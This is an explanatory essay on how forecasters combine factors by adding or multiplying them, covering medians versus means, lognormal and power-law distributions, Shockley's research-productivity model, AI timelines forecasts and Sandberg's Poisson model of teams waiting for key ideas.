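# Combining many small factors in models of technological progress and risk

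## Factors, outcomes and rules for combining them

Forecasts of technology usually combine several estimates into one number, such as a machine's capability in ten years, the date it will reach some milestone, or the probability that it will cause a disaster. The factors combined can include research ideas, numbers of researchers, improvements to components, risks and safeguards. The function that combines their values into one outcome is the aggregation rule. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, surveys the mathematics of such functions and insists that anyone who uses one should justify the choice, because no function suits every problem.

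If ten teams each improve a technology by 10%, the total improvement depends on how their gains combine. If each gain is worth a tenth of the original technology's performance, the gains add, and the result is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.0 times the original. If each team improves by a tenth on whatever the others have already achieved, the gains multiply, and the result is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 times the original. If the ten changes are parts of a single redesign that runs only when every part works, one failure leaves the technology where it was, even if the other nine changes succeed. With thirty teams, the gap between adding and multiplying is much larger, because adding gives 4.0 times the original and multiplying gives 17.4.

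The right rule depends on how the improvements fit together in the system. If a chip performs 10% more operations a second and a program gets 10% more out of each operation, the gains multiply, and the combined output is 1.21 times the original. Time savings often add. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports four successive reductions in the start-up time of a training run, which together saved 13.2 minutes, or 41% of the total. The savings from different techniques add because each technique removes a different segment of the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the run can begin. The paper also warns against reading too much into the sum, because its engineers measured each change against the step before it. Savings measured this way always add up to the total, even if the changes interact, and each change might have accounted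 for a different share if the order had been different.

A better test is to try the changes in various combinations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this with five published improvements to a small language model, keeping the data and training budget fixed and running each selected combination twice from different random starting points. The gains mostly combined, with small interactions that reappeared in the repeat runs. This is decent evidence that separately measured gains give a usable first guess at the combined effect in small models, but it leaves open what happens in much larger ones.

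The right rule for combining factors can also change as the quantities grow. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, gives an example from household finances in *Additive, multiplicative, and exponential economics*. For a poor person, each coin simply adds its face value. Someone with a little capital can buy, resell and borrow, so a good opportunity multiplies what they already have. Over a long enough time, reinvestment makes the money grow exponentially. A forecaster who learned the additive rule from the poor person's finances would badly misjudge this exponential growth.

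### Levels, dates and probabilities

Forecasters build three kinds of outcome from factors, and a rule that makes sense for one kind can be nonsense for another.

A level is an amount, such as a capability or a cost. The cost of a machine is the sum of the costs of its parts. Its performance may be the product of several factors, as with the chip and the program. The scarcest input may instead limit the level. For example, a bakery with flour for 100 loaves and oven time for 40 can bake only 40, even if it gets more flour.

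A model can forecast a date by estimating a waiting time. Suppose three pieces of work need 2, 3 and 7 years. The wait is 12 years if each must finish before the next can start, 7 if they run side by side and the goal needs all of them, and 2 if they run side by side and any one is enough. (A goal may instead need a certain number of ideas that turn up at unpredictable moments, which requires a different rule.) *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the last so that the order could not change, and added the estimated months between them to date the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Adding is safe only if no month of work is counted twice, so Lifland estimated just 1.4 months for the step to handling several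 interacting software projects, since most of the difficulty already lay in other steps. The forecasters have since replaced the model, including its dates, but it still illustrates the method clearly.

The remaining kind of outcome is a probability, which can never exceed 1, so the factors cannot simply be added. Ten separate dangers with a 10% chance each do not make disaster certain. A conjunctive model requires several conditions to hold together, so the probability of the outcome can be no higher than that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough, so the probability can be no lower than that of the most likely condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates both with examples from AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, modelled existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring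 six conditions together, while Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued that any one of several conditions could cause catastrophe. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since a real disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

The arithmetic is simplest when the factors are independent, meaning that learning the value of one doesn't help a forecaster predict the others. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ten independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is also about 35%, so the chance of at least one is about 65%. Multiplying the ten teams' gains increased the total because each factor was above 1, whereas multiplying probabilities below 1 shrinks the result.

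### Means, medians and spread

A forecaster rarely knows a factor exactly, but can represent it as a random quantity, which is a number whose value is uncertain, together with a probability for each value it might take. Suppose one stage of a project could last 1, 2 or 9 months, each equally likely. The mean duration, which is the average weighted by probability, is (1 + 2 + 9) / 3 = 4 months. The median, which the duration is equally likely to be above or below, is 2 months. The mean is higher because the 9-month possibility raises it without changing the median.

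The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the distances are 3, 2 and 5 months, so the standard deviation is about 3.6 months. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, roughly 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. Quoting those ranges is misleading when a quantity is lopsided. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, cite a measurement of insulin in rat blood with a mean of 296 and a standard deviation of 172. Two standard deviations below the mean is −48, an impossible concentration. Many quantities in technology forecasts, such as costs and delays, cannot fall below zero either.

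The difference between mean and median causes more trouble when factors are combined. Consider two independent stages that run one after the other, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 months. Means always add, so the mean total is 8 months. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 months, so the median total is 10 months. A planner who added the two stages' medians, 2 months each, would estimate only 4 months.

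The same thing happens in real forecasts. For the step to handling large and complex codebases, Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a median of 3 months and an 80% range of half a month to 18 months. They used a lognormal distribution, which is skewed, so these figures imply a mean of about 8 months. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that setting every input of a model to its median sometimes gives a date far from the median of the model's simulations, which draw all the inputs at random many times. The post also corrects newspapers, including the Guardian, that had compared the most likely year in an old forecast with a median-based date from a newer one. In April 2025 the models had 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's overall median was 2030, so comparing the two statistics makes a forecast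 appear to move even when nobody has changed their mind.

The median and the mean are both correct summaries, but they are useful for different purposes. In the redesign that needs all ten parts, if each part has an independent 90% chance of working, the technology has a 35% chance of becoming 2.59 times better and otherwise stays as it was. The median result is 1.0, or no gain, while the mean is 1.56, which is not a possible outcome. An investor with a hundred such projects should care about the mean, but someone with only one will more likely than not see no gain.

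### Logarithms, and what "small" and "many" assume

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. Logarithms turn products into sums. The logarithm of 100 is 2, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the logarithm of their product, 100,000, is 2 + 3 = 5. For the ten teams, the logarithm of 1.1 is 0.0414, ten times that is 0.414, and 10 to the power 0.414 is 2.59, as before. Logarithms also give a fair way to divide credit for a product. If one change makes a program 100 times faster and another makes it 10 times faster, the program becomes 1,000 times faster overall. The logarithms of the two speedups are 2 and 1, so the first change gets two thirds of the credit and the second gets one third.

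*The Common Patterns of Nature* (Frank, 2009) gives this conversion as one reason scientists so often treat outcomes as sums. Another is that multiplying small changes comes to nearly the same thing as adding them. Two gains of 1% multiply to 1.0201, against 1.02 by addition, which is a negligible difference. This approximation needs care in forecasting, because the total change has to be small as well as each individual change. Ten gains of 1% multiply to 1.105, against 1.10 by addition, but ten gains of 10% multiply to 2.59, against 2.00 by addition.

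Describing the factors as "many" also assumes that, in Frank's words, "no fluctuation tends to dominate". When that holds and the contributions are independent and add up, their fluctuations partly cancel, and the total tends towards a bell curve whatever the shape of the separate distributions. For example, the total of a hundred independent contributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 10 rather than 100, because the variances add.

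Height roughly meets the condition that no single factor dominates the total, since many influences each shift it slightly and none makes one adult three times as tall as another. Wealth does not meet it, because one fortune can outweigh all the others. If one person in a group has a billion dollars and a thousand others have 100,000 dollars each, the billionaire holds 91% of the group's money. A forecaster who knew the other thousand fortunes exactly would still know very little about the total. Some technical progress is similarly concentrated in a few factors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains in the efficiency of training language models up to 2023 to two changes, measured on a logarithmic scale and under the paper's own extrapolation assumptions.

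### Independence and shared causes

The assumption that factors are independent needs particular care, because it is easy to make without noticing and can change an answer by a factor of fifty. Suppose a household has two alarm clocks, both plugged into the wall, and each fails on one night in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both clocks fail on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose each clock still fails on one night in a hundred, but half of those failures come from power cuts. The second clock gives no protection against a power cut, so both fail on about one night in 200, or nearly twice a year.

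Conditional probability is used to combine factors that may depend on each other. The conditional probability of B given A is the chance of B given that A has happened. The chance that both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, whether or not the two are independent. For example, suppose a new chip has a 50% chance of arriving on time, and a program has an 80% chance of success if it does and a 20% chance if it does not. The program's overall chance of success is then 50%. The chance that the chip arrives on time and the program succeeds is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Multiplying the two overall chances would give 25%, which is too low because the program is more likely to succeed when the chip is on time.

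Shared causes also distort dates. If the two stages of 1, 2 or 9 months always last equally long because they share a cause, the possible totals are 2, 4 and 18 months. The mean is still 8, but the median falls from 10 to 4, and the chance of the full 18 months rises from one in nine to one in three. Lifland and Jurkovic built a milder version of this into their simulations. They drew the lengths of the stages with a positive correlation (a tendency to be long or short together), reasoning that whatever makes one capability hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too.

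The bell curve also depends on the assumption of independence. *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) traces both the normal and the lognormal curve to forces that act independently, with effects that add for the normal and multiply for the lognormal. The mathematics does not always require strict independence, and Frank describes a version of the theorem behind the bell curve in which each value depends on those before it. A cause common to all the factors is a bigger problem, because it can correlate them all. Correlation runs from −1, for factors that move in exactly opposite directions, to 1, for factors that move in perfect step, and independent factors have a correlation of 0. If the hundred contributions with a standard deviation of 1 have a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, the standard deviation of their total rises from 10 to 33.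 With ten thousand contributions, it rises from 100 to about 3,160.

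## Adding contributions and multiplying them

The sum of many independent contributions becomes more predictable relative to its size as their number grows, while the product of many independent factors becomes less predictable. Both results follow from the same theorem about sums, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

### Sums and the bell curve

Suppose an outcome is the sum of n independent contributions, each with mean m and standard deviation s. The means add, so the total has mean nm. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, also add, so the total has variance ns² and standard deviation s√n. As a fraction of the mean, the standard deviation is s√n / (nm), or (s/m) / √n.

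For example, suppose each contribution is worth either 0 or 20 with equal probability, so its mean and standard deviation are both 10. The total of 100 independent contributions has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, or 10% of the mean. With 10,000 contributions, the standard deviation falls to 1% of the mean. A forecaster can therefore predict the total closely without predicting any single contribution. This only works if the contributions are independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation would stay above about 32% of the mean, however many contributions were added.

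The central limit theorem describes the shape of the total's distribution. In its simplest version, the contributions are independent and share one distribution with finite variance. If we subtract nm from the total and divide by s√n, the distribution of the result approaches a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as n grows. In the example, each contribution can take only two values, yet the total of 100 contributions lies within 200 of its mean about 96% of the time, close to the bell curve's 95%. A more general version allows different distributions but requires, roughly, that each contribution's share of the total variance shrink towards zero as n grows.

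One very large contribution breaks that condition. If we add to the hundred a contribution that is equally likely to be 0 or 2,000, it accounts for 99% of the variance. The total is then near 1,000 half the time and near 3,000 the other half. The mean is 2,000, but the total is almost never close to it. Adding another hundred small contributions would still leave a gap between the two groups of totals.

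The theorem also fails when the contributions have infinite variance, which can happen if they follow a power law. In a power law, the chance that a contribution exceeds x is proportional to x^−α, where α is a positive constant. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* explains that the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and that the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. If α is 1, one contribution in ten exceeds 10 times the minimum and one in a thousand exceeds 1,000 times the minimum. Larger contributions keep turning up as more are collected, so the average keeps rising instead of settling.

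### Products and the lognormal curve

If P is the product of n positive factors, then ln P = ln f₁ + ln f₂ + … + ln fₙ, where ln is the natural logarithm (base e ≈ 2.718). The central limit theorem applies to this sum under conditions given in *Log-normal distribution from a process that is not multiplicative but is additive* (Mouri, 2013). The logarithms of the factors must have finite variances, none may dominate the others, and they must not depend strongly on one another. Under these conditions, ln P tends towards a bell curve, and P towards a lognormal distribution.

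If the logarithms of 25 independent factors each have a standard deviation of 0.3, each factor lies between 0.74 and 1.35 times its median roughly two thirds of the time. When the factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add up to 25 × 0.3² = 2.25, so the logarithm of the product, ln P, has a standard deviation of 1.5. The middle 68% of outcomes therefore run from about 0.22 to 4.5 times the median, a twentyfold range. If the 25 quantities were added instead, each with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, the total would have a standard deviation of only 6% of its mean.

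If ln P has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median of P is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). The mean is larger because adding an amount to the logarithm raises the outcome by more than subtracting the same amount lowers it. Starting from an outcome of 100, adding 1.5 to the logarithm gives 448, and subtracting 1.5 gives 22. For the 25 factors, the mean is e^1.125, or about 3.1 times the median, and only 23% of outcomes exceed the mean. If the results of many projects followed this distribution, the best 10% would produce about 59% of the total.

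Correlation has an even larger effect on a product than on a sum. If the logarithms of the 25 factors had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the standard deviation of ln P would rise from 1.5 to about 2.8. If ln P still followed a bell curve, the mean of P would then be about 46 times its median instead of 3.1 times.

The mean of a product of random factors can grow even when most outcomes are losses. Young's *Lecture 4* (2009), a set of slides on fluid mixing, gives the example of a share whose value doubles each year with probability 3/8 and halves with probability 5/8. Its mean value grows by a factor of 17/16 a year, so after 30 years the mean is about 6.2 times the original value. But the most likely combination is 11 doublings and 19 halvings, which leaves 1/256 of the original value, and an investor has only an 11% chance of at least breaking even.

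When many factors are multiplied, simulations can miss the rare outcomes that produce much of the mean. Suppose that 30 factors each equal 2 or ½ with equal probability. The most likely product is 1, while the mean is 1.25³⁰, or about 808. Around 60% of that mean comes from sequences with at least 24 doublings, which occur about once in 1,400 trials. The teaching page *Random multiplicative processes* explains that a simulated average fluctuates greatly until there are enough trials to sample these rare events properly. Fitting a lognormal curve can also give the wrong mean, because the central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution much better than its tails, and Young shows that the mean can depend on those tails. In this example, the fitted curve would give a mean of about 1,350 instead of 808.

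The two rules soon give very different results, even when the factors are known exactly. Fifty improvements of 10% give 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 6 times the original performance if they add, and 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times if they multiply. The fiftieth improvement adds a tenth of the original performance under the additive rule, the same as the first, but 10.7 times the original performance under the multiplicative rule, which is more than the combined gain from all fifty under the additive rule. After five improvements, however, the totals are 1.5 and 1.61, so a technology's early record may not be enough to tell which rule it follows.

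### Shockley's account of research productivity

William Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) used a product of factors to explain why a few researchers publish far more than others. Some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak. The logarithms of the publication rates roughly followed a bell curve, so the rates themselves were roughly lognormal. At the Los Alamos laboratory, 161 men published 258 papers in four years. More than a third of the men published nothing, and a small fraction wrote most of the papers.

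William Shockley suggested that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, lists them: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the journal's changes. If a researcher's chances of clearing the hurdles are p₁, p₂ and so on, their rate of publication is proportional to the product p₁p₂…p₈. Someone who is 50% more likely than a colleague to clear each hurdle publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Someone who almost always fails at one hurdle publishes very little, however good they are at the rest.

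The factor of 26 requires the weaker researcher to clear each hurdle at most two-thirds of the time, because the stronger one is 50% more likely to clear it and no probability can exceed 1. At that limit, the weaker researcher completes about 4% of attempted papers and the stronger one completes them all. The example therefore assumes that ordinary researchers abandon or fail at nearly everything they start, unless the factors also include speed, which has no such maximum.

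Shockley was also interested in pay. According to the blog post, the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50% to 100% more than the average while producing ten times as much. A manager who wants the most papers for the money should therefore hire top researchers, even at higher salaries. This reasoning assumes that top researchers would be just as productive without their colleagues. Commenters on the post pointed out that collaborators can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one researcher scores 1.5 on four of the hurdles and 0.5 on the other four, and a second has the opposite strengths. Alone, each has a product of 0.32. If each does only the tasks they are good at, the pair's product is 25.6, or 81 times what either could achieve alone.

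The number of factors is uncertain too. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener 1968) found that three were enough to reproduce Shockley's curves. Zener assumed that each factor was equally likely to take any value from zero up to a maximum. The average of such a factor is half its maximum, so the average product of three is one eighth of the largest possible product. At Los Alamos the average was 258/161, or 1.6 papers, which implies a maximum of about 13, and the resulting curve closely matched the data. A product of so few factors is not lognormal, and Zener's curve reproduced the departures from the lognormal that Shockley had found. Zener had long told students that research demands curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, and was pleased that the number was three. But the curve can't identify the factors, and a few that vary widely can produce much the same spread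 as many that vary less.

Later counts consistently show that output is extremely unequal, but they differ on the exact shape of the distribution. The main rival to the lognormal is the power law, which Alfred Lotka proposed in 1926 after counting the papers of chemists and the contributions of notable physicists. According to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), his law states that about 60% of authors produce one paper, and the number who produce n papers is 1/n² of the number who produce one. *Publish or perish* examined more than 3 million authors in a database covering 1969 to 2004 and found that a lognormal curve and two joined power laws both fitted their output well. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (2009) used a lognormal curve for most authors in six journals and a power law for the most prolific. *Productivity Beliefs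 and Efficiency in Science* (2025) also found power laws among the most productive 20% and 1% of researchers.

*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) provides the strongest recent support for the lognormal. It tested the fit with simulated data and found that about 46% of samples drawn from the fitted lognormal curve differed from the curve more than the real data did, so the data are consistent with it. But the test covered only a group of highly productive researchers, and it does not show why their output is lognormal.

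Abilities are only one possible source of the factors. The same paper mentions cumulative advantage, in which success brings attention and funding that lead to more success. The 25 factors in the earlier calculation could just as easily be 25 years of good and bad luck, each multiplying the resources left by the year before. Researchers of equal ability would then end up with very different records. *The fair reward problem* (2019) considers luck-based mechanisms of this kind alongside Shockley's explanation. Counts of papers cannot separate the two explanations because they measure only the product of the factors. A better test would measure the separate abilities early in people's careers and see whether their product predicts later output better than their sum does.

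### How one quantity can pass from addition to multiplication

Sandberg gives the example of money, which adds for the poor and multiplies for people with capital. The shift from one to the other requires no sudden change in the underlying process. Suppose someone saves $2,000 a year and earns 5% on their existing wealth W, so that W grows by 2,000 + 0.05W each year. Most of the growth comes from new savings, a fixed amount, until wealth reaches $40,000, and after that from returns, which are proportional to wealth.

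Starting from nothing, this saver has about 11,000 dollars after five years, close to the 10,000 that simple addition predicts, and a graph of the balance over that period would look almost like a straight line. After about 14 years, the yearly returns exceed the yearly savings. After 50 years the saver has about 419,000 dollars, of which 100,000 is savings.

*Additive, multiplicative, and exponential economics* connects the rules to how people think about money. It makes sense for someone with very little to seek more income or lower prices and to avoid reaching zero, while the growth rate matters most for a wealthy investor with a long horizon. People often apply the wrong rule. Sandberg's example is someone with large investments who drives across town to save cents on coffee filters. He presents this account as a plausible rule of thumb and offers no data on how households behave. He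 also expects growth to meet limits, since an economy can absorb only so much investment before returns diminish or delays set in.

A skewed distribution does not prove that multiplication produced it. Even in the post's additive world, people who meet at random and exchange random amounts end up with an exponential distribution of wealth, in which many have little and a few have a lot.

### Dividing credit

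When contributions add, each one's share of the total is clear, but when they multiply, there is no unique way to divide the credit. Suppose a program handles 100 requests a second, and one change doubles its speed while another triples it. Together they raise it to 600, a gain of 500. Alone, the doubling would have added 100 and the tripling 200, so the remaining 200 requires both changes. In general, if two changes produce fractional gains of a and b, their combined effect is (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, and the ab term can't be credited to either change alone.

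Different methods of accounting divide that shared part differently:

| Method | Credit to the doubling | Credit to the tripling | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling comes first | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Tripling comes first | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Average of the two orders | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Shares of the logarithm | 193 | 307 | 500 |
| Loss from removing each change alone | 300 | 400 | 700 |

Averaging over the orders and dividing by logarithms both treat the changes consistently, but they are conventions, and the program's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Anyone who splits the fall in the price of solar panels among its causes faces a similar choice. The problem gets worse as the number of factors rises. With fifty multiplying improvements of 10%, the gains each would make alone add up to 5 times the original performance, but the total gain is about 116 times, so more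 than 95% of it comes from the improvements acting in combination.

The effect of a specific change can still be calculated. Removing the doubling from the finished program would reduce throughput by 300 requests a second, and improving either factor by a further 10% would raise the total by 10%. A manager deciding what to fund next needs to know what such an improvement would cost for each factor, because the factor with the largest share of past credit may be the most expensive to improve further.

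### Testing which rule holds

The most direct way to test whether the effects of two changes add or multiply is to measure a system with neither change, with each alone, and with both. Suppose it scores 100 with neither, 120 with the first and 150 with the second. If the effects add, the score with both should be 100 + 20 + 50 = 170. If they multiply, it should be 100 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 180. A score of 150 would fit neither rule, and might mean that the first change does nothing once the second is in place.

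An engineer can run the same test backwards by removing changes from a finished system, as AI researchers often do with training methods. In the multiplicative case, removing only the first change lowers the score from 180 to 150, and removing only the second lowers it to 120. These separate losses of 30 and 60 add up to 90, but removing both changes lowers the score by only 80. In the additive case, the separate losses would add up to the joint loss. If the two changes are backups for each other, like a pair of alarm clocks, removing either alone may barely lower the score, while removing both lowers it a great deal. Someone who tested only single removals would then conclude that neither change was important.

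The test is difficult when effects are small, because the two rules give nearly the same score and few measurements are precise enough to tell them apart. Testing many changes at once helps, since the gap between the rules widens with each added change. Trying every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 measurements, but an engineer can learn a lot from 57: the system with none of the changes, each change alone, each of the 45 pairs, and all ten together.

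Whether contributions add or multiply also depends on how the outcome is measured. If two changes each multiply a program's speed, they add to the logarithm of that speed. Researchers can therefore correctly report that the same improvements add on a logarithmic scale or multiply when speed is measured in operations per second. A forecaster has to choose the scale before deciding whether to add or multiply contributions.

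When experiments are impossible, the distribution of outcomes gives some evidence of whether factors add or multiply. If the logarithms of the outcomes form a bell curve and the outcomes themselves do not, multiplication is a reasonable first guess. But Mouri proved that sums of many skewed positive quantities can also look lognormal. For example, suppose ten independent waiting times are added together, each usually short but occasionally long (an exponential distribution). Skewness measures lopsidedness and is zero for a bell curve. The total has a skewness of 0.63, while its logarithm has a skewness of only about −0.3, so a lognormal curve fits the total better even though the times were added. As more waiting times are added, the total approaches a bell curve, but the lognormal remains the better fit along the way.

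Multiplying factors can also produce a power law instead of a lognormal. Mitzenmacher describes a model in which a person's income halves with probability 2/3 or doubles with probability 1/3 at each step. Repeated steps lead towards a lognormal distribution if there is no minimum income, but to a power law if there is one. Mixing people who have been through different numbers of steps can also produce a power law among the highest incomes. This may be why the curves for scientists' output are so hard to tell apart, since researchers of different ages have had different numbers of years to build on their success.

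Records over time allow a more informative test. The next gain does not depend on the current level under an additive rule, but is proportional to it under a multiplicative rule. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, applied this test to total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Across countries and periods, they found strong evidence for additive growth over exponential growth, which growth theory usually assumes. The evidence was strong even when they began by treating the additive model as unlikely. Professional forecasts also fitted the additive model better.

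*Additive Growth*, an earlier working paper, describes additive growth as a series of straight lines whose slope changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. A forecaster who extended any one of these lines would have missed the next change. A straight line also doesn't prove that the effects of individual ideas add. Productivity that rises from 10 to 11 to 12 to 13 gains 1 unit each time, but it can also be described as multiplying through gains of 10%, 9.1% and 8.3%. Ideas could therefore multiply one another and still produce a straight line, if the percentage gain from each new idea shrank at the right rate.

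## Waiting for several ideas: the cooks-and-broth model

Models that add or multiply factors give some reward for every improvement. Some goals give no reward until the last missing idea arrives, so a forecaster has to estimate how long a team will take to have enough ideas. Anders Sandberg models this in the blog post *Adding cooks to the broth*. In his model, a goal (his example is AI) needs k separate key ideas. Each of N equally good researchers has ideas at an average rate of λ a year, and the project lasts y years. Sandberg asks how likely the project is to succeed and how much extra researchers improve its chances.

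### From yearly trials to random arrivals

The simplest version treats each year of a researcher's work as a trial with a fixed chance of producing an idea. Sandberg starts with this version but drops it because the algebra is messy. The yearly version also limits a researcher to one idea a year, which matters a great deal when success is unlikely. In his example, the goal needs ten ideas, the project lasts ten years and each researcher averages 0.09 ideas a year. With yearly trials, a lone researcher would need an idea every year, which has a chance of 0.09¹⁰, or about 35 in a trillion. With monthly trials at 0.75% each, the average number of ideas is the same, but several can arrive in one year. The chance of ten or more rises to about 3 in 100 million, nearly 900 times as high.

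Shortening the trials to days, hours and seconds leads to a Poisson process, in which events occur randomly and independently at a constant average rate. If the average number of ideas over the whole project is μ, the chance of exactly n ideas is e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. The lone researcher has μ = 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. This gives a 41% chance of no ideas, a 37% chance of exactly one, and about 4 chances in 100 million of the ten needed to reach the goal.

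Poisson processes are easy to combine, because the rates of independent ones add. A team of N researchers therefore has ideas at a rate of λN a year and can expect λNy of them by the end. The team fails if it has k − 1 ideas or fewer, so

Pr(success) = 1 − Σ e^(−λNy) (λNy)ⁿ / n!,

where the sum runs over n from 0 to k − 1.

The rate, the number of people and the time appear in this formula only as the product λNy, so ten researchers working for ten years have the same chance as a hundred working for one year, or as one researcher working for ten years who has ideas ten times as often. This exchange of people for time assumes that no idea needs a minimum amount of time. If testing an idea takes two years, a hundred people can't finish in one. Sandberg also assumes that running a large team adds no overhead.

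For his case, the formula gives these results:

| Researchers | Expected ideas | Chance of success | Added by one more researcher (percentage points) | Chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.000004% | 0.002 | 456 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.002% | 0.05 | 26 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.7% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 86% | 4.4 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 18 | 98% | 0.6 | 1.01 |

### How long the team waits

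In the same model, the time between ideas follows an exponential distribution, so the wait for k ideas is the sum of k such gaps and follows an Erlang distribution. To finish at time t, a team with rate λN must already have exactly k − 1 ideas and then have one more at that moment. The probability density of finishing at t is therefore the Poisson probability of having k − 1 ideas by then, multiplied by λN.

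The mean wait is k/(λN) and the standard deviation is √k/(λN). Ten researchers who need ten ideas wait 11.1 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. They have about a one in ten chance of finishing within 6.9 years and about a one in ten chance of taking more than 15.8. Sandberg warns that when problems are hard, there is a significant risk of being unlucky for a long time. A lone researcher who needs ten ideas waits 111 years on average, with a standard deviation of 35 years.

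The relative spread of the wait shrinks as the number of ideas needed, k, grows, as it does for other sums of independent contributions. The standard deviation is 100% of the mean wait for a goal that needs one idea, 32% for ten ideas and 10% for a hundred. Goals that depend on many small discoveries are therefore easier to date, if the forecaster knows the rate at which ideas arrive.

The model also affects how much a record of failure should discourage a forecaster. The hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. For a goal that needs one idea, the hazard rate is constant, so the expected remaining wait is the same after twenty years without success as it was at the start. For ten researchers who need ten ideas, the hazard rate rises from about 0.008% per year at year two to 20% per year at year ten. Forecasters should therefore expect such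 a project to have no success early on, even if it is going well.

### Where another researcher helps most

A little extra effort changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have finished exactly one idea short. The chance of success therefore rises with λNy at a rate equal to the probability of having exactly k − 1 ideas, which is highest when λNy = k − 1. Each extra researcher adds more than the one before until that point, and less after it. In Sandberg's case, ten researchers reach the turning point of nine expected ideas, and the tenth and eleventh each add about 11.7 percentage points to the chance of success.

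Adding researchers brings rising returns only if the goal needs more than one idea, and returns rise for longer when it needs more ideas. If it needs one, the first researcher adds the most and returns fall from the start. If it needs two, returns rise until the chance of success is 26%. When the number of ideas needed, k, is large, returns rise until the chance is close to 50%.

Sandberg concludes that extra researchers make a long-shot project "roughly exponentially more likely to succeed". If the growth were exponential, each extra researcher would multiply the chance of success by the same factor. In his example, the factor falls from 456 for the second researcher to 26 for the third and 1.3 for the eleventh. He acknowledges that the curve is "not quite exponential" and eventually flattens, but it departs from an exponential from the start.

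A power law describes unlikely successes better. When λNy is much smaller than 1, the chance of success is close to (λNy)^k / k!, so it grows in proportion to N^k. Doubling a very small team then multiplies the chance by up to 2^k, which is 1,024 for ten ideas. In Sandberg's case, the expected number of ideas for a lone researcher is 0.9, which is not very small, so doubling the team multiplies the chance by only 456.

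Sandberg advises adding researchers when they are unlikely to succeed and managing them better when they already have a good chance. But a researcher who multiplies a tiny chance by 456 may still be better used elsewhere. The second researcher adds only 0.002 percentage points to the chance of success, while the eleventh adds thousands of times as much. Suppose a funder has ten researchers and two equally valuable projects like this one. Putting all ten on one project gives a 41% chance of success, whereas putting five on each gives only a 3.4% chance that either succeeds. With thirty researchers, the funder should split them, because each team of fifteen would have an 86% chance. The advice to add people to long shots makes most sense for a funder who can add enough of them to reach the point where each extra researcher raises the chance of success substantially.

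### Whether any ten ideas will do

The formula treats ideas as interchangeable, which is reasonable if a project has a very large stock of possible improvements and any ten would be enough. But suppose the goal requires ten specific ideas, and the team still has 0.9 ideas a year in total, each equally likely to be any of the ten. The team finds a particular idea at a rate of 0.09 a year, so the chance of finding it within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%. The chance of finding all ten is 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 41% when any ten ideas will do. The mean wait rises from 11 years to about 33.

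In this second case, the team can still expect nine ideas in ten years, but only about six of them will be different. Once only one idea is missing, nine out of ten ideas the team comes up with are rediscoveries, so finding the last one takes 11 years on average and causes much of the delay. The team would need about 27 researchers to have the same 41% chance as ten researchers whose ideas are interchangeable.

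Goals with several possible solutions fall between these cases. If there are twenty useful ideas and any ten of them are enough, the ten researchers have a 15% chance. As the number of possible ideas grows, repeats become rare and the chance approaches Sandberg's 41%.

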